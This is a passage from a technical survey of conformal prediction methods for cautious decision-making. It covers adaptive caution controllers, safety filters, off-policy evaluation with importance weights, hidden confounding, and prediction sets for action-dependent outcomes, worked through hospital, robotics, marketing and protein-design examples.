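In the second simulation, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt, and the controller sets the belt's speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of dropping an item is 20% at full speed and falls in proportion to the speed, but the controller isn't given this information. With a target of 5% failures, the right speed is 0.25. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, the controller did as well as a program given this speed in advance. Two standard trial-and-error algorithms exceeded the 5% limit.

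Greater safety substantially reduces the robot's output, from an average of 8 items grasped per step at full speed to 4.75 at a quarter of full speed.

In the third simulation, a program trades a stock every hour for five years and may lose at most 25% a year on its losing trades. When its predictions were slightly informative, the controller earned the second-highest return, behind a strategy that traded on every prediction and broke the loss limit. When the predictions were slightly worse than chance, the controller still kept to the limit, but its losses stayed close to it. A sensible trader with such predictions would stop trading. The controller kept trading because its losses were within the limit and it does not factor in whether the trades earn anything.

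The same thing can happen in the doctor's problem. λ falls after every harmless case, so the doctor becomes steadily less cautious and eventually starts sending sick patients home. The agent's average loss therefore tends to rise to the target ε rather than stay well below it.

### What an average over time permits

A long run without errors also allows many errors later. Suppose the doctor screens 5,000 healthy people in a row. λ falls by 0.002 each time, or by 10 in total. If an outbreak then makes every patient sick, the doctor sends 102 of them home before λ returns to its starting value. The average loss over the whole period is 102/5,102, or 2.0%, as the theorem guarantees.

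A floor under λ prevents this. With a floor of 0, at most 11 sick patients in a row can go home before everyone gets tests. The floor doesn't weaken the bound, because it can only raise λ above the plain update's value. The agent's designer has to add this simple safeguard, because the theorem doesn't require it.

A larger step η shrinks the excess in the bound but makes caution swing more widely. Suppose a harmless case lowers λ by 1 and a loss raises it by 49. If λ starts at 0, the doctor sends one sick patient home and then tests the next 49 patients, which brings λ back to 0. The average loss is exactly 2%, but the X-rays played no part in any decision. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) describes this behaviour in general. Updates with a constant step can "bounce around" the best setting, so that the errors cancel on average while performance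 stays poor.

For prediction sets, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out when this instability is unavoidable. If each set had exactly a 10% chance of missing, a million independent cases would produce about 100,000 misses, with a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 has to keep the number within 181 of 100,000. It can do this only by making sets too small after a run of unusually few misses and too large after a run of unusually many, even though the underlying distribution hasn't changed.

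Gui and colleagues prove that if the permitted deviation in the number of misses grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of cases, a method can stay within it on every data sequence and still do as well as split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the cases are independent. They also prove that under a tighter limit, the error in coverage at individual moments must add up faster. Their own method uses ordinary split conformal sets and overrides them only when the count of misses is about to leave the permitted range. For an agent that expects mostly stable conditions, this is a better design than one that reacts to every miss.

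None of these methods guarantees coverage over a particular short period. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes software for forecasting time series, states that long-run calibration does not imply coverage in every local window. A hospital could meet its yearly coverage target even if its prediction sets missed the true outcome for most patients in one week.

### Counting severity

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts by the same amount after a minor miss as after a disastrous one. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this severity-blindness in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*. In their version, a miss counts as 1 + w × cost, where w is a weight that the designer chooses. The cost lies between 0 and 1 and is positive only if the system breaks a safety constraint. The long-run average of this number equals α, so the system breaks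 the constraint at most a fraction α of the time and the average cost is at most α/w. With α = 0.1 and w = 10, the average cost is at most 0.01.

In four simulated control tasks, the proposed method broke the constraints less often than the standard one and had a lower cost. The results for one task, in which a car has to climb a hill, allow a closer comparison.

| Method | Target α | Constraint broken | Average cost | Task score (lower is better) |
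|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |

At the same α, the cost-aware method is much safer. But the standard method with α = 0.01 does better than the cost-aware method with α = 0.1 on all three measures. So on this task, some or all of the improvement may come from the stricter effective target, which a designer can also get by choosing a smaller α. The cost-aware method still has the advantage of a separate bound on average cost, which the standard method lacks.

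A conformal controller already responds more strongly to severe accidents if the loss is larger for them. But one step raises λ by less than η, so even the worst possible accident may leave the agent well short of safe behaviour.

### The fallback has to exist

A prediction set always has a safe fallback, because it can contain every outcome. When the output is an action instead, a safe setting may not exist, and proving that one does requires assumptions about the world. Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, applied a conformal controller to a robot moving among other agents. To show that a cautious enough setting exists, they assumed that the errors in the predicted positions and velocities have upper limits. This assumption is reasonable if all the agents move at bounded speeds in a closed space, but the data can't confirm it.

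*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a fallback policy that is itself learned and has not been certified safe. A neural network estimates how safe each action is, and the vehicle switches to the fallback when that estimate, minus a margin that adapts to past errors, is too low. The theorem limits how often the network's next estimate falls below the predicted lower bound. This concerns errors in the network's predictions, so a network that fails to detect a hazard at all can still satisfy the theorem. The researchers therefore call the guarantee soft.

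They tested the method on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles, in runs of 1,000 steps.

| Policy | Steps the network rated unsafe | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed margin | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive margin, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive margin, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive margin reduced unsafe steps by up to a factor of seven compared with a fixed one, but it also modestly reduced the number of goals. Most of the loss in goals came from using any filter at all, which cut their number by about four fifths.

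*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses a conformal controller to let weaker AI models restrain a stronger one. Several overseer models each score every possible action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. The agent takes the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty. If every other action has some penalty, a large enough λ always makes the agent choose the baseline. Overman and Bayati assume the baseline causes no loss, so the decisions are eventually safe with K = 1.

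λ must be larger when the overseers are worse at recognizing danger. Suppose a harmful action is worth 5 more than the baseline to the agent. If its penalty is 10, λ = 0.5 is enough to rule it out. If the overseers hardly notice a difference and the penalty is 0.1, λ has to reach 50. If λ starts at 0 and η = 0.1, the excess in the bound is 6/t in the first case and 501/t in the second. The guarantee still holds with poor overseers, but the agent may do a great deal of harm before the excess becomes small.

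One test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical choices. In ten runs of 100 steps through one game, an unconstrained agent committed violations at 21.5% of steps. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the violation rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, and the average rewards were 39.5, 49.0 and 55.5. The unconstrained agent averaged 54.0, so the loosest target did not reduce the average reward. In a second test, on an agent that writes code, the rates were also close to their targets. In the game, the loss counted only violations beyond those of the baseline, which was the available action with the fewest violations, so the agent had a zero-loss fallback at every step, which few real settings provide.

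### Losses that arrive late, wrong or never

The controller can respond only to losses it observes, but a delay in observing them has a limited effect. Overman and Bayati show that if every loss becomes known within D steps, the excess grows by at most D/t. For a doctor who learns each patient's true condition up to 200 patients later, the bound on the excess rises from 11/t to 211/t.

Random errors in the reported losses also average out, at a rate of 1/√t, but a consistent error does not. If half of the sick patients who go home never come back, the doctor records only half of the losses. The controller then holds the recorded rate at 2% while the true rate is 4%, however long it runs.

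Sometimes the agent gets no feedback on its actions. For example, tests give a doctor a confirmed diagnosis, but the doctor may never hear from a patient who went home without them. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that can either issue a prediction set or ask for the true label in each case, but not both. The agent asks for labels in a randomly chosen fraction T^(−1/3) of T cases, which is 10% of 1,000 cases or 1% of a million. Because the choice is random, the labelled cases give an unbiased estimate of how any threshold would have done across all cases, including the unlabelled ones. Expected coverage falls short of the target by at most an amount of order T^(−1/3), even if requests for labels count as misses.

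For the hospital, this means testing some patients at random, even those with plainly normal X-rays. The proof also requires the sequence of cases to be fixed in advance, so it can't depend on what the agent does. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), an agent that may decline to answer keeps its error rate under control with partial feedback, but the limited feedback may make it abstain more often and take longer to reach the target if its confidence scores are poor.

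### Learning through harm

A conformal controller detects that a setting is too bold only when that setting causes a loss. With this rule, the agent can't become bolder without accepting some harm. If ε = 0, λ never falls, and the total loss over all time is at most (λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K, which is again 11 for the doctor who starts at λ₁ = 0. That is a strong guarantee if the losses are mild. But if the doctor starts at λ₁ = 1 to avoid even mild losses, λ never moves, and the doctor orders tests for every patient indefinitely.

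It is acceptable to make a clerical error or drop an item while learning the right setting, but not to cause a fatal accident. Overman and Bayati therefore say that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with checks on individual actions. If the first catastrophe ends the run, its loss cannot average out over later periods.

The bound is also weakest in the early period. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that an adaptive method needs a long warm-up among real people before its long-run safety guarantee is meaningful. The paper instead simulates how people would respond to a plan and calibrates on those simulated responses before the robot moves.

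## Predicting the results of a policy from another policy's data

An agent that adjusts its caution online has to cause some harm before it finds the right setting. Offline policy evaluation, also known as off-policy evaluation, predicts the results of a policy before anyone uses it. It predicts them for one policy, the target policy, from records of another, the behaviour policy. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, describes a doctor who wants to assess a new treatment. A randomized trial may be slow, expensive or unethical, so the doctor can instead use the records of past patients, whose treatments other doctors chose for their own reasons.

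### One outcome and the average outcome

Most methods for offline evaluation estimate the target policy's value, or average utility, and some add a confidence interval. Conformal methods give a prediction interval for the outcome of a single new case, or of a single episode when the agent makes several decisions in a row. The two kinds of interval can rank policies differently. Suppose a steady policy always has a utility of 7, while a volatile one has a utility of 10 for 85% of patients and 0 for the rest, and a hospital has seen 10,000 patients under each. Confidence intervals for the average would favor the volatile policy, which averages about 8.5, but the lower ends of 90% prediction intervals would favor the steady one, because the volatile policy's interval must include 0.

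| | Steady policy | Volatile policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 7 | 8.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 7 to 7 | 8.43 to 8.57 |
| Lower prediction limit, α = 0.1 | 7 | 0 |
| Lower prediction limit, α = 0.2 | 7 | 10 |

The volatile policy is clearly better on average, and more data would make this more certain. But an agent that cares about the utility it will reach at least 90% of the time should choose the steady policy. At α = 0.2, the volatile policy is the better choice, because its failures fall within the 20% of outcomes that the limit excludes.

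*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a policy's average outcome over all starting points from its average outcome for one starting point, such as a particular stage of a disease. The second is more specific, but it is still an average over many possible outcomes. In the simulations in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022), intervals designed for such averages contained individual outcomes much less often than the intended 90%.

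### Why a new policy changes the outcomes

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) studies the simplest setting, in which the agent sees a case, chooses one action and observes one outcome. In a clinic, for example, a new policy changes the outcomes only by changing how often patients get each treatment. It doesn't change which patients arrive or how a given treatment affects them.

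Suppose that, among a hospital's patients with the same symptoms, 80% recover with a drug and 40% without it. If the behaviour policy gives the drug to 10% of them, 44% recover (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40%). If the target policy gives it to 90%, 76% recover. This change in the recovery rate is a concept shift, but the hospital knows what caused it and can correct for it.

The correction uses weighted conformal prediction, with importance weights that depend on the outcome as well as the patient.

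1. From one part of the records, learn how likely each outcome is after each action. If nobody knows the behaviour policy, estimate that too.
2. For any patient and outcome, divide the outcome's probability under the target policy by its probability under the behaviour policy. In the example, the weight is 0.76/0.44 = 1.73 for a recovery and 0.24/0.56 = 0.43 otherwise.
3. Calibrate on the remaining records with these weights. The new patient's weight depends on the unknown outcome, so test each possible outcome separately. For a numerical outcome, Taufiq and colleagues try 100 values.

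If the weights are exact, the set contains the new patient's outcome under the target policy with probability at least 1 − α. If the weights are estimated, coverage falls by at most half their average absolute error over the behaviour policy's data. For example, an average absolute error of 0.1 lowers coverage by at most five percentage points.

A hospital with a model of the outcomes could also skip the calibration and take an interval directly from the model. In a simulation with 5,000 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target, these intervals fell short of the target once the policies differed.

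| Method | Coverage, same policy | Coverage, largest change | Average length, same policy | Average length, largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taufiq and colleagues | 90% | 91% | 9.08 | 9.97 |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 90% | 85% | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Outcome model alone | 90% | 87% | 8.78 | 8.33 |
| Weighted quantiles of past outcomes | 89% | 94% | 24.14 | 43.12 |

The last method gives every case the same interval, which makes the interval very wide. In a second test, on records of how relevant websites were to users, ordinary conformal prediction's coverage was instead too high, rising from 91% to 96% as the policies became more different. The coverage of Taufiq and colleagues' method stayed between 89% and 91%.

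### Keeping the cases that fit the target policy

The weights in step 2 require a good model of the outcomes, which is often the hardest thing to learn. Zhang and colleagues avoid needing this model by selecting past cases so that treatments occur as often as they would under the target policy.

Drawing a treatment for each past patient from the target policy, and keeping the patient if it matches the one in the record, selects the wrong mix of patients. Of 1,000 patients in the example, 100 got the drug and 900 did not. The procedure would keep 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, which is 90 patients from each. Half of the selected patients would have had the drug, but the target policy would give it to 90%.

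Zhang and colleagues draw each treatment with a probability proportional to its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. These ratios are 9 for the drug and 1/9 for no drug, so the procedure draws the drug 98.8% of the time. It keeps about 99 patients who had the drug and 11 who did not, the same mix as under the target policy. The procedure may keep some kinds of patients more often than others, and a second set of weights corrects for this covariate shift.

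If the hospital knows the behaviour policy, as in a randomized experiment, coverage is at least 1 − α for any sample size, even if the outcome model is wrong. If it has to estimate the behaviour policy, coverage approaches this level only as the data grow. The selection is random and discards many cases, so Zhang and colleagues repeat it up to 100 times and combine the intervals.

The method was tested on an experiment with two million daily users of a video platform, some of whom saw a pop-up window recommending the search function. The outcome was how often a user searched, which varied widely between users. Four versions of the method had coverage between 89.6% and 91.0%, against a target of 90%.

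### How much the old data can tell

The selection keeps only about 110 of the 1,000 patients in the drug example. Weighting all 1,000 doesn't help much, because their effective sample size is only about 123. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes effective sample size as the number of fully informative examples in the data. Here 100 patients have a weight of 9 and 900 have a weight of 1/9. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,111, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/8,111. The same holds for any risky action that the behaviour policy takes 10% of the time and the target policy takes 90% of the time.

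Weights based on outcomes are less extreme. If the 440 patients who recovered each get a weight of 1.73 and the other 560 get 0.43, the effective sample size is about 706. But these weights don't give the hospital more evidence about the drug, because computing them requires knowing how patients do on the drug, and the hospital has only 100 records of that.

A cautious agent often wants a small α, which makes the shortage worse. With 110 selected cases of equal weight, α has to be at least 1/111, or about 0.9%, before the method can exclude any outcome.

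### Weights over many decisions

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its decisions. With ten decisions like the one above, an episode's weight can reach 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The target policy takes the risky action all ten times in 35% of episodes, but the behaviour policy does so in only one in ten billion. The behaviour policy's records will therefore almost never include the target policy's most common sequence of actions.

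*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, if the weights of successive decisions are independent and have the same distribution, the average squared weight of an episode is the average squared weight of one decision, raised to the power of the number of decisions. In the example this is 8.11¹⁰, or about 1.2 billion, so about 1.2 billion recorded episodes provide as much information as one episode of the target policy.

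Even a small difference between policies compounds over an episode. If the behaviour policy takes an action 40% of the time and the target policy takes it 50% of the time, 1,000 episodes of ten decisions each have an effective sample size of about 665. With 100 decisions per episode, the effective sample size falls to about 17.

Medical records often have this problem. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report an effective sample size of 1.9 for 500 patients when the target policy uses a language model to choose treatments. One patient had two thirds of the total weight, even though the researchers had capped 47% of the single-decision ratios. They note that this effective sample size doesn't apply to their other estimate, which comes from a fitted model of long-term results. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding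 Masquerading as Improvement*, found an effective sample size of about 94 for 44,894 patients (0.21%) in a Korean stroke registry with only two decisions per patient.

If the target policy always chooses the same action in the same situation, any episode with even one action that differs from the policy's choice has a weight of zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) notes that the analyst in effect discards all such episodes.

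### Conformal intervals for whole episodes

Zhang and colleagues extended their selection method to sequences of decisions by keeping an episode only if every action matches. In simulations with two to five decisions and 2,000 episodes, coverage was generally close to 90%. But the number of matching episodes falls exponentially with the number of decisions, and Zhang and colleagues leave longer sequences as an open problem. With the 10% and 90% policies, the method would keep about one episode in 63,000 after five decisions.

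Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, worked with episodes of 20 and 40 decisions. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. They describe their method as predicting the policy's value, but the guarantee covers the total reward of one episode. To estimate the weight for a starting state and a total reward, they average the weights of all training episodes that have both. This requires many episodes for each combination, so it suits small problems.

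They also changed the score so that the two ends of the interval have separate thresholds. An ordinary interval for numerical outcomes extends equally far on both sides of a central prediction, which here comes from the behaviour policy. Suppose that prediction is 100, and the target policy's outcomes usually fall between 120 and 140. A symmetric interval has to run from 60 to 140 to cover this range. With separate thresholds, the interval can run from 120 to 140.

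In the test, an agent managed a small warehouse with random demand. The behaviour policy followed a good plan 60% of the time and otherwise picked an order size at random. The target policies followed the same plan between 35% and 85% of the time. With 20 decisions, the symmetric intervals kept 90% coverage but became long when the policies differed. The new intervals were shorter and had better coverage. A method without a conformal guarantee lost coverage quickly as the difference between the policies grew, especially with 40 decisions. The agent knew both policies exactly, but a hospital would not have this information.

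Neither method works if the process never ends, because the total reward is then never observed. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a few observed rewards with a model of the rest, discounting later rewards by a factor γ per step.

1. Train a model to predict the distribution of future reward from each state under the target policy.
2. From each calibration state, add up the next k observed rewards. Then add a random draw from the model for everything after that, discounted by γᵏ.
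3. Use the distance between this total and the model's average prediction as the nonconformity score.
4. Sample calibration cases in proportion to weights that correct for the k observed actions and for differences in the starting states. Compute the threshold, repeat with new samples and combine the intervals.

Each weight is now a product of k ratios, however long the process runs. With the 10% and 90% policies, the largest possible product is 9 for k = 1 and 59,049 for k = 5. But a small k makes the result depend more on the model. As the data grow, coverage is at least 1 − α minus an error from the weights and an error from the model. The bound on the model's error contains the square root of γᵏ, which falls by only 36% when k rises from 1 to 5 with γ = 0.8.

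Gan and colleagues tested values of k from 1 to 5 on two simulated processes with γ = 0.8, using 400 and 200 episodes of 30 steps. Coverage was close to 90% throughout, but the intervals became longer as k increased. Intervals taken directly from the model covered too little. However, the behaviour and target policies were similar. In one process, the behaviour policy left the first state 40% of the time and the target policy 50%.

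Even at k = 5, about a third of the total discount weight falls on rewards that come from the model. If an action causes a disaster ten steps later and the model hasn't learned this, the calibration scores won't show it either.

Mandyam and colleagues use a model to generate artificial episodes where real ones are scarce. Their method, CP-Gen, calibrates an interval for the difference between real and artificial returns and adds it to the simulator's average return. In four domains, including real intensive-care records, their intervals contained the reference values at the intended rate. However, an interval for individual differences may not contain their average. If the difference is 0 in 95% of episodes and −1,000 in the rest, a 90% interval can contain only 0, while the average is −50.

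### Actions the records never show

All these methods need overlap, which means that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action the target policy might take in the same situation. If the hospital never gave a drug to patients over 80, its records can't show how the drug would affect them, and the importance weight would require dividing by zero. As Chen and colleagues explain, the data then determine only a range of possible results, and its width depends on the analyst's other assumptions.

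A cautious hospital can count every such patient as a failure. If the target policy would give the drug to patients over 80 in 4% of cases, and α = 0.1, failures among the other patients may make up at most 6% of all cases. If the gap affects more than 10% of cases, the hospital can't guarantee more than the lowest possible utility.

A gap in the data is more likely to matter in longer episodes. If the target policy has an independent 1% chance of taking an untried action at each decision, about 39% of episodes with 50 decisions contain at least one such action.

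Estimated weights can hide the problem, as they can with new kinds of patient. An estimated behaviour policy usually gives an untried action a small positive probability, so the action gets a finite weight.

### Reasons the records leave out

A hospital's data can have good overlap and still lead to wrong predictions. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look strong, but don't record how strong they look. Patients on the drug will recover more often even if it does nothing. This is hidden confounding, and the methods above assume there is none. In Taufiq's medical example, the assumption means that the records contain all the information doctors used to choose treatments.

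A larger data set doesn't remove the error, but an analyst can ask how much confounding would be needed to change the conclusion. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the true odds of each action differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor of Γ. With Γ = 1, the estimated behaviour policy is exactly right. If the estimated probability of an action is 10% and Γ = 2, the true probability is between 5.3% and 18.2%. If the target policy takes that action 90% of the time, the weight is between 4.95 and 17.1, instead of exactly 9.

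To check whether a loss limit holds, the method assumes the least favourable weights. It gives the largest possible weight to every past case with a loss above the limit and the smallest possible weight to every other past case. It uses a separate part of the data to get an upper bound on the new case's weight.

For example, doctors seem to have given a drug to half of all patients at random, and 5% of those who got it had a loss above 20. The hospital wants to give it to everybody. With Γ = 2, the bad cases may count twice as much as the others, so up to 9.5% of patients could have a loss above 20. With enough data, the hospital can still certify 20 as the loss limit at α = 0.1. It can't do so with Γ = 3, because up to 13.6% of patients could then exceed that limit.

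The right value of Γ can't be determined from the records. Ek and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for several values, up to the largest at which the limit is still useful. Someone who knows the hospital then has to judge whether the doctors could have relied on unrecorded signs that strongly. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, apply the same bound to intervals for one patient's outcome under a particular treatment. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) cautions that if an interval misses the value it should contain, the treatment effect may really differ, or the confounding may be at least as strong as Γ.

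Rhee found a problem that this kind of check doesn't address. In a standard evaluation, a learned policy for stroke patients improved the reward by 0.0101 over the doctors' choices, a small but highly significant difference. A test for hidden confounders suggested that only a very strong one could explain it. But the reward depended on patients' disability after three months, which mostly reflects how ill they were on arrival. After Rhee subtracted the part of the reward predicted by their condition on arrival, the improvement fell to 0.0025, indistinguishable from zero. This result concerns an average, but a prediction interval for the same reward would also mix the effect of treatment with the severity of the stroke.

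### Approving a policy by its lower limit

A hospital can use the lower prediction limit to decide whether to adopt a policy. It first fixes the target policy, α and the lowest utility it will accept, say 4. It then computes the limit from records that were not used to design the policy, and approves the policy only if the limit is at least 4. Ek and colleagues describe the equivalent certificate for losses, which uses an upper limit.

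Suppose the hospital approves the policy and the next patient's utility is below 4. That utility is then also below the limit, which happens with probability at most α. The approval depends only on old records, and the next patient is independent of them, so

probability of approval × share of patients below 4 ≤ α.

At α = 0.1, a policy that leaves half of all patients below 4 has at most a 20% chance of approval, and one that leaves 20% below 4 has at most a 50% chance. With a large effective sample size, the real chance is usually much smaller. A hospital that wants a stronger guarantee can use a stricter limit, such as the version by Jin and colleagues that holds with high probability over the calibration data.

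The limits from Taufiq and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues vary between patients, so the hospital can also approve the new policy for some patients and keep the existing treatment for the rest. If it uses the new policy only for patients whose limit is at least 4, at most a fraction α of all patients get the new policy and end up below 4. Among those who get it, the fraction who end up below 4 can exceed α, as in any small group.

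With exact weights, this criterion becomes more cautious as relevant evidence becomes scarcer. When the policies differ greatly, the new case can have more than a fraction α of the total weight, and the lower limit then drops to the lowest possible utility. The hospital then rejects the policy for lack of evidence, even if the policy is good. Capping the weights can remove this protection, since the limit may stay high when there are hardly any relevant cases. The guarantee also applies only to a policy fixed in advance, because comparing many policies on the same records and choosing the one with the highest limit favours policies whose limits are too high by chance.

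## When the agent's own choices change its data

A hospital that approves a policy by its lower prediction limit has to fix the policy before it looks at the records. A learning agent can't do that, because it keeps changing its policy in response to data from its own actions. These choices can void the guarantee the agent relies on. Its action may change the outcome a prediction set was meant to contain, and its search for better results may lead it to cases unlike the calibration data. If it compares many policies on the same records, it also tends to pick one that looks safer than it is.

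### One prediction set for each action

In the X-ray task, the patient has the same condition whatever the doctor does, so a single prediction set can inform the choice among all four actions. But recovery depends on the treatment, so *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) gives each action its own set, containing the plausible outcomes if the agent takes that action. Under the paper's version of the max-min rule, the agent takes the action with the highest worst-case utility over its own set.

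Even if each action's sets have 90% coverage, the sets for the actions chosen by the max-min rule can be wrong more than 10% of the time. The rule favours actions with promising sets, and some sets look promising only because they are wrong. Suppose 100 patients can have either of two treatments. For ten patients, the first treatment's set contains only full recovery, although the treatment would do nothing for them. For ten others, the second treatment's set is wrong in the same way. All the other sets contain both partial and full recovery, and are right. Each treatment's sets then have 90% coverage. But the max-min rule gives the first ten patients the first treatment and the other ten the second, so the chosen treatment's set is wrong for 20 of the 100 patients. With five treatments, it could be wrong for half of them.

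Zheng and Jin instead require policy-coupled coverage, meaning that the set for the action the max-min rule selects must contain that action's outcome with probability at least 1 − α. The action's worst utility over its set is then a valid utility certificate. They also prove that if this coverage is all the agent knows, no policy does better than the max-min rule in the least favourable population. This result extends Kiyani and colleagues' theorem to outcomes that depend on the action.

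Coverage under every possible policy is a stricter requirement than policy-coupled coverage, but Zheng and Jin show that it doesn't lower the best achievable average certificate. Given sets with policy-coupled coverage, one can enlarge the set of every action that the rule doesn't select until it contains all outcomes. The enlarged sets can't miss, so no policy has more misses than the max-min policy. Enlarging them can only lower the worst utility of the unselected actions, so the rule still selects the same action with the same certificate.

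### Settling the policy before calibration

Policy-coupled coverage is circular because the prediction sets determine the action, and the action determines which set must contain the true outcome. Zheng and Jin avoid this by choosing the policy on separate data. Their method requires records of past cases, actions and outcomes, along with the probability that the behaviour policy assigned to each action.

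1. On one part of the records, train a model of the outcome after each action. For any case and coverage level, the model then gives the action that reaches the highest utility with that probability.
2. On a second part, set a price for coverage, as in Risk-Averse Calibration. Use the lowest price at which the model's coverage levels average at least 1 − α. This settles which action the policy takes in every case.
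3. From a third part, keep only the cases whose recorded action matches the policy's. Weight each one by 1 divided by the behaviour policy's probability of that action.
4. Set the price again, now using the lowest one at which the certificates hold for a share 1 − α of the total weight, with the new case counted as a failure. This changes the certificates and the sets but not the actions.

Since the policy no longer changes, the kept cases differ from the new case only by a covariate shift, which the weights correct. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for any sample size if the agent knows the behaviour policy.

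In a simulation with three actions, four outcomes and 30,000 cases per run, the two-stage procedure's coverage was close to its target. Risk-Averse Calibration, which predicts the outcome without considering the action, fell slightly short. Acting on the outcome model without calibration also missed the target. The two-stage procedure had the highest average certificate of the three at every α from 0.02 to 0.20.

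### An email campaign

Zheng and Jin also used records of 64,000 customers from a randomized marketing campaign. One third of the customers got no email and two thirds got an advertisement. The outcome was whether the customer visited the website. The researchers chose the following utilities.

| Action | Customer doesn't visit | Customer visits |
|---|---|---|
| No email | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Email | 0.10 | 0.90 |

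The calibration set was 20% of the records, or 12,800 customers. If the policy sent no emails, its choice would match the recorded action for only about 4,300 of them.

The two-stage procedure's coverage was close to the target at every α, while Risk-Averse Calibration's was above it. The two-stage procedure also had the higher average certificate. At small α, both methods emailed almost nobody, and the two-stage procedure's certificates were higher because its sets were smaller. The certificate for "no email" is 0.25 when the set contains both outcomes and 0.40 when it excludes a visit. At larger α, the two-stage procedure sent more emails than Risk-Averse Calibration, and nearly all of them had a set containing only a visit, which gives a certificate of 0.90.

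The comparison is between certificates, though, and average utility can fall even when the average certificate rises. Suppose every customer has a 10% chance of visiting without an email and a 20% chance with one. If nobody gets an email, a certificate of 0.40 holds for 90% of customers. At α = 0.2, coverage only has to be 80%, so the agent can email one customer in seven with a certificate of 0.90, even though that certificate holds only 20% of the time. Overall coverage is then exactly 80%, and the average certificate rises from 0.40 to 0.47. But average utility falls from 0.385 to 0.367, because the expected utility is only 0.26 for a customer who gets an email. This can happen because, as with Risk-Averse Calibration, coverage has to hold only on average over customers. The results don't show whether it happened in the campaign.

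### Designs unlike the data

Even if the agent can't influence the outcome of a case, it can influence which cases it meets. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who wants a protein that glows more brightly than any measured so far. The engineer measures some proteins, trains a model on them and makes a new protein that the model predicts will be very bright. The new protein is likely to be unusual, and the model may have overestimated its brightness. The model's errors on ordinary proteins therefore give little information about its error on this one.

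Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift. The relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, because a protein's brightness doesn't depend on how it was chosen. But the distribution of new inputs depends on the training data, and ordinary importance weighting requires that distribution to be fixed. If the new protein had been in the training data in place of one of the old ones, the engineer would have trained a different model and designed different proteins.

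The corrected weights take this into account. To weight an old protein, the method swaps it with the new one, so that the new protein is in the training data and the old one is not. It then computes the probability that the engineer, working from that data, would have designed the old protein, and divides this by the old protein's probability in the original sample. The new protein's brightness is unknown, so the method repeats the calculation for each candidate value. With these weights, coverage is at least 1 − α for any model and any sample size, provided the original sample could have included every protein the engineer might design.

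The calculation can be slow. With 96 measured proteins and 111 candidate values for the brightness, a direct approach requires training 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. For some simple models, including linear ones, Fannjiang and colleagues reduce this to 97. The engineer can also avoid the problem by training the model on one part of the data and calibrating on the rest. Once the model is fixed, the designs don't depend on the calibration data, so ordinary importance weights are enough, but this leaves fewer proteins for training.

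An engineer often knows the weights exactly, unlike a hospital whose patients have changed, because the engineer chose both how to sample the original proteins and how to generate new designs. Fannjiang and colleagues used another laboratory's brightness measurements for 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein. They trained on 96, 192 or 384 variants drawn at random, then sampled designs with a probability that grew exponentially with predicted brightness. At their strongest setting, a prediction 0.5 units higher made a protein about 20 times as likely to be sampled.

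Prediction sets tend to get larger as the designs move further from the data. Suppose a designed protein has a weight of 20 and the 96 measured proteins have an average weight of about 1. The designed protein then holds 20/116, or 17%, of the total weight. Because this is more than α = 0.1, its set has to contain every possible brightness. With 384 measured proteins, it would hold only 5%, and the set could exclude some values. An engineer who sees a very wide set knows that the prediction has little support.

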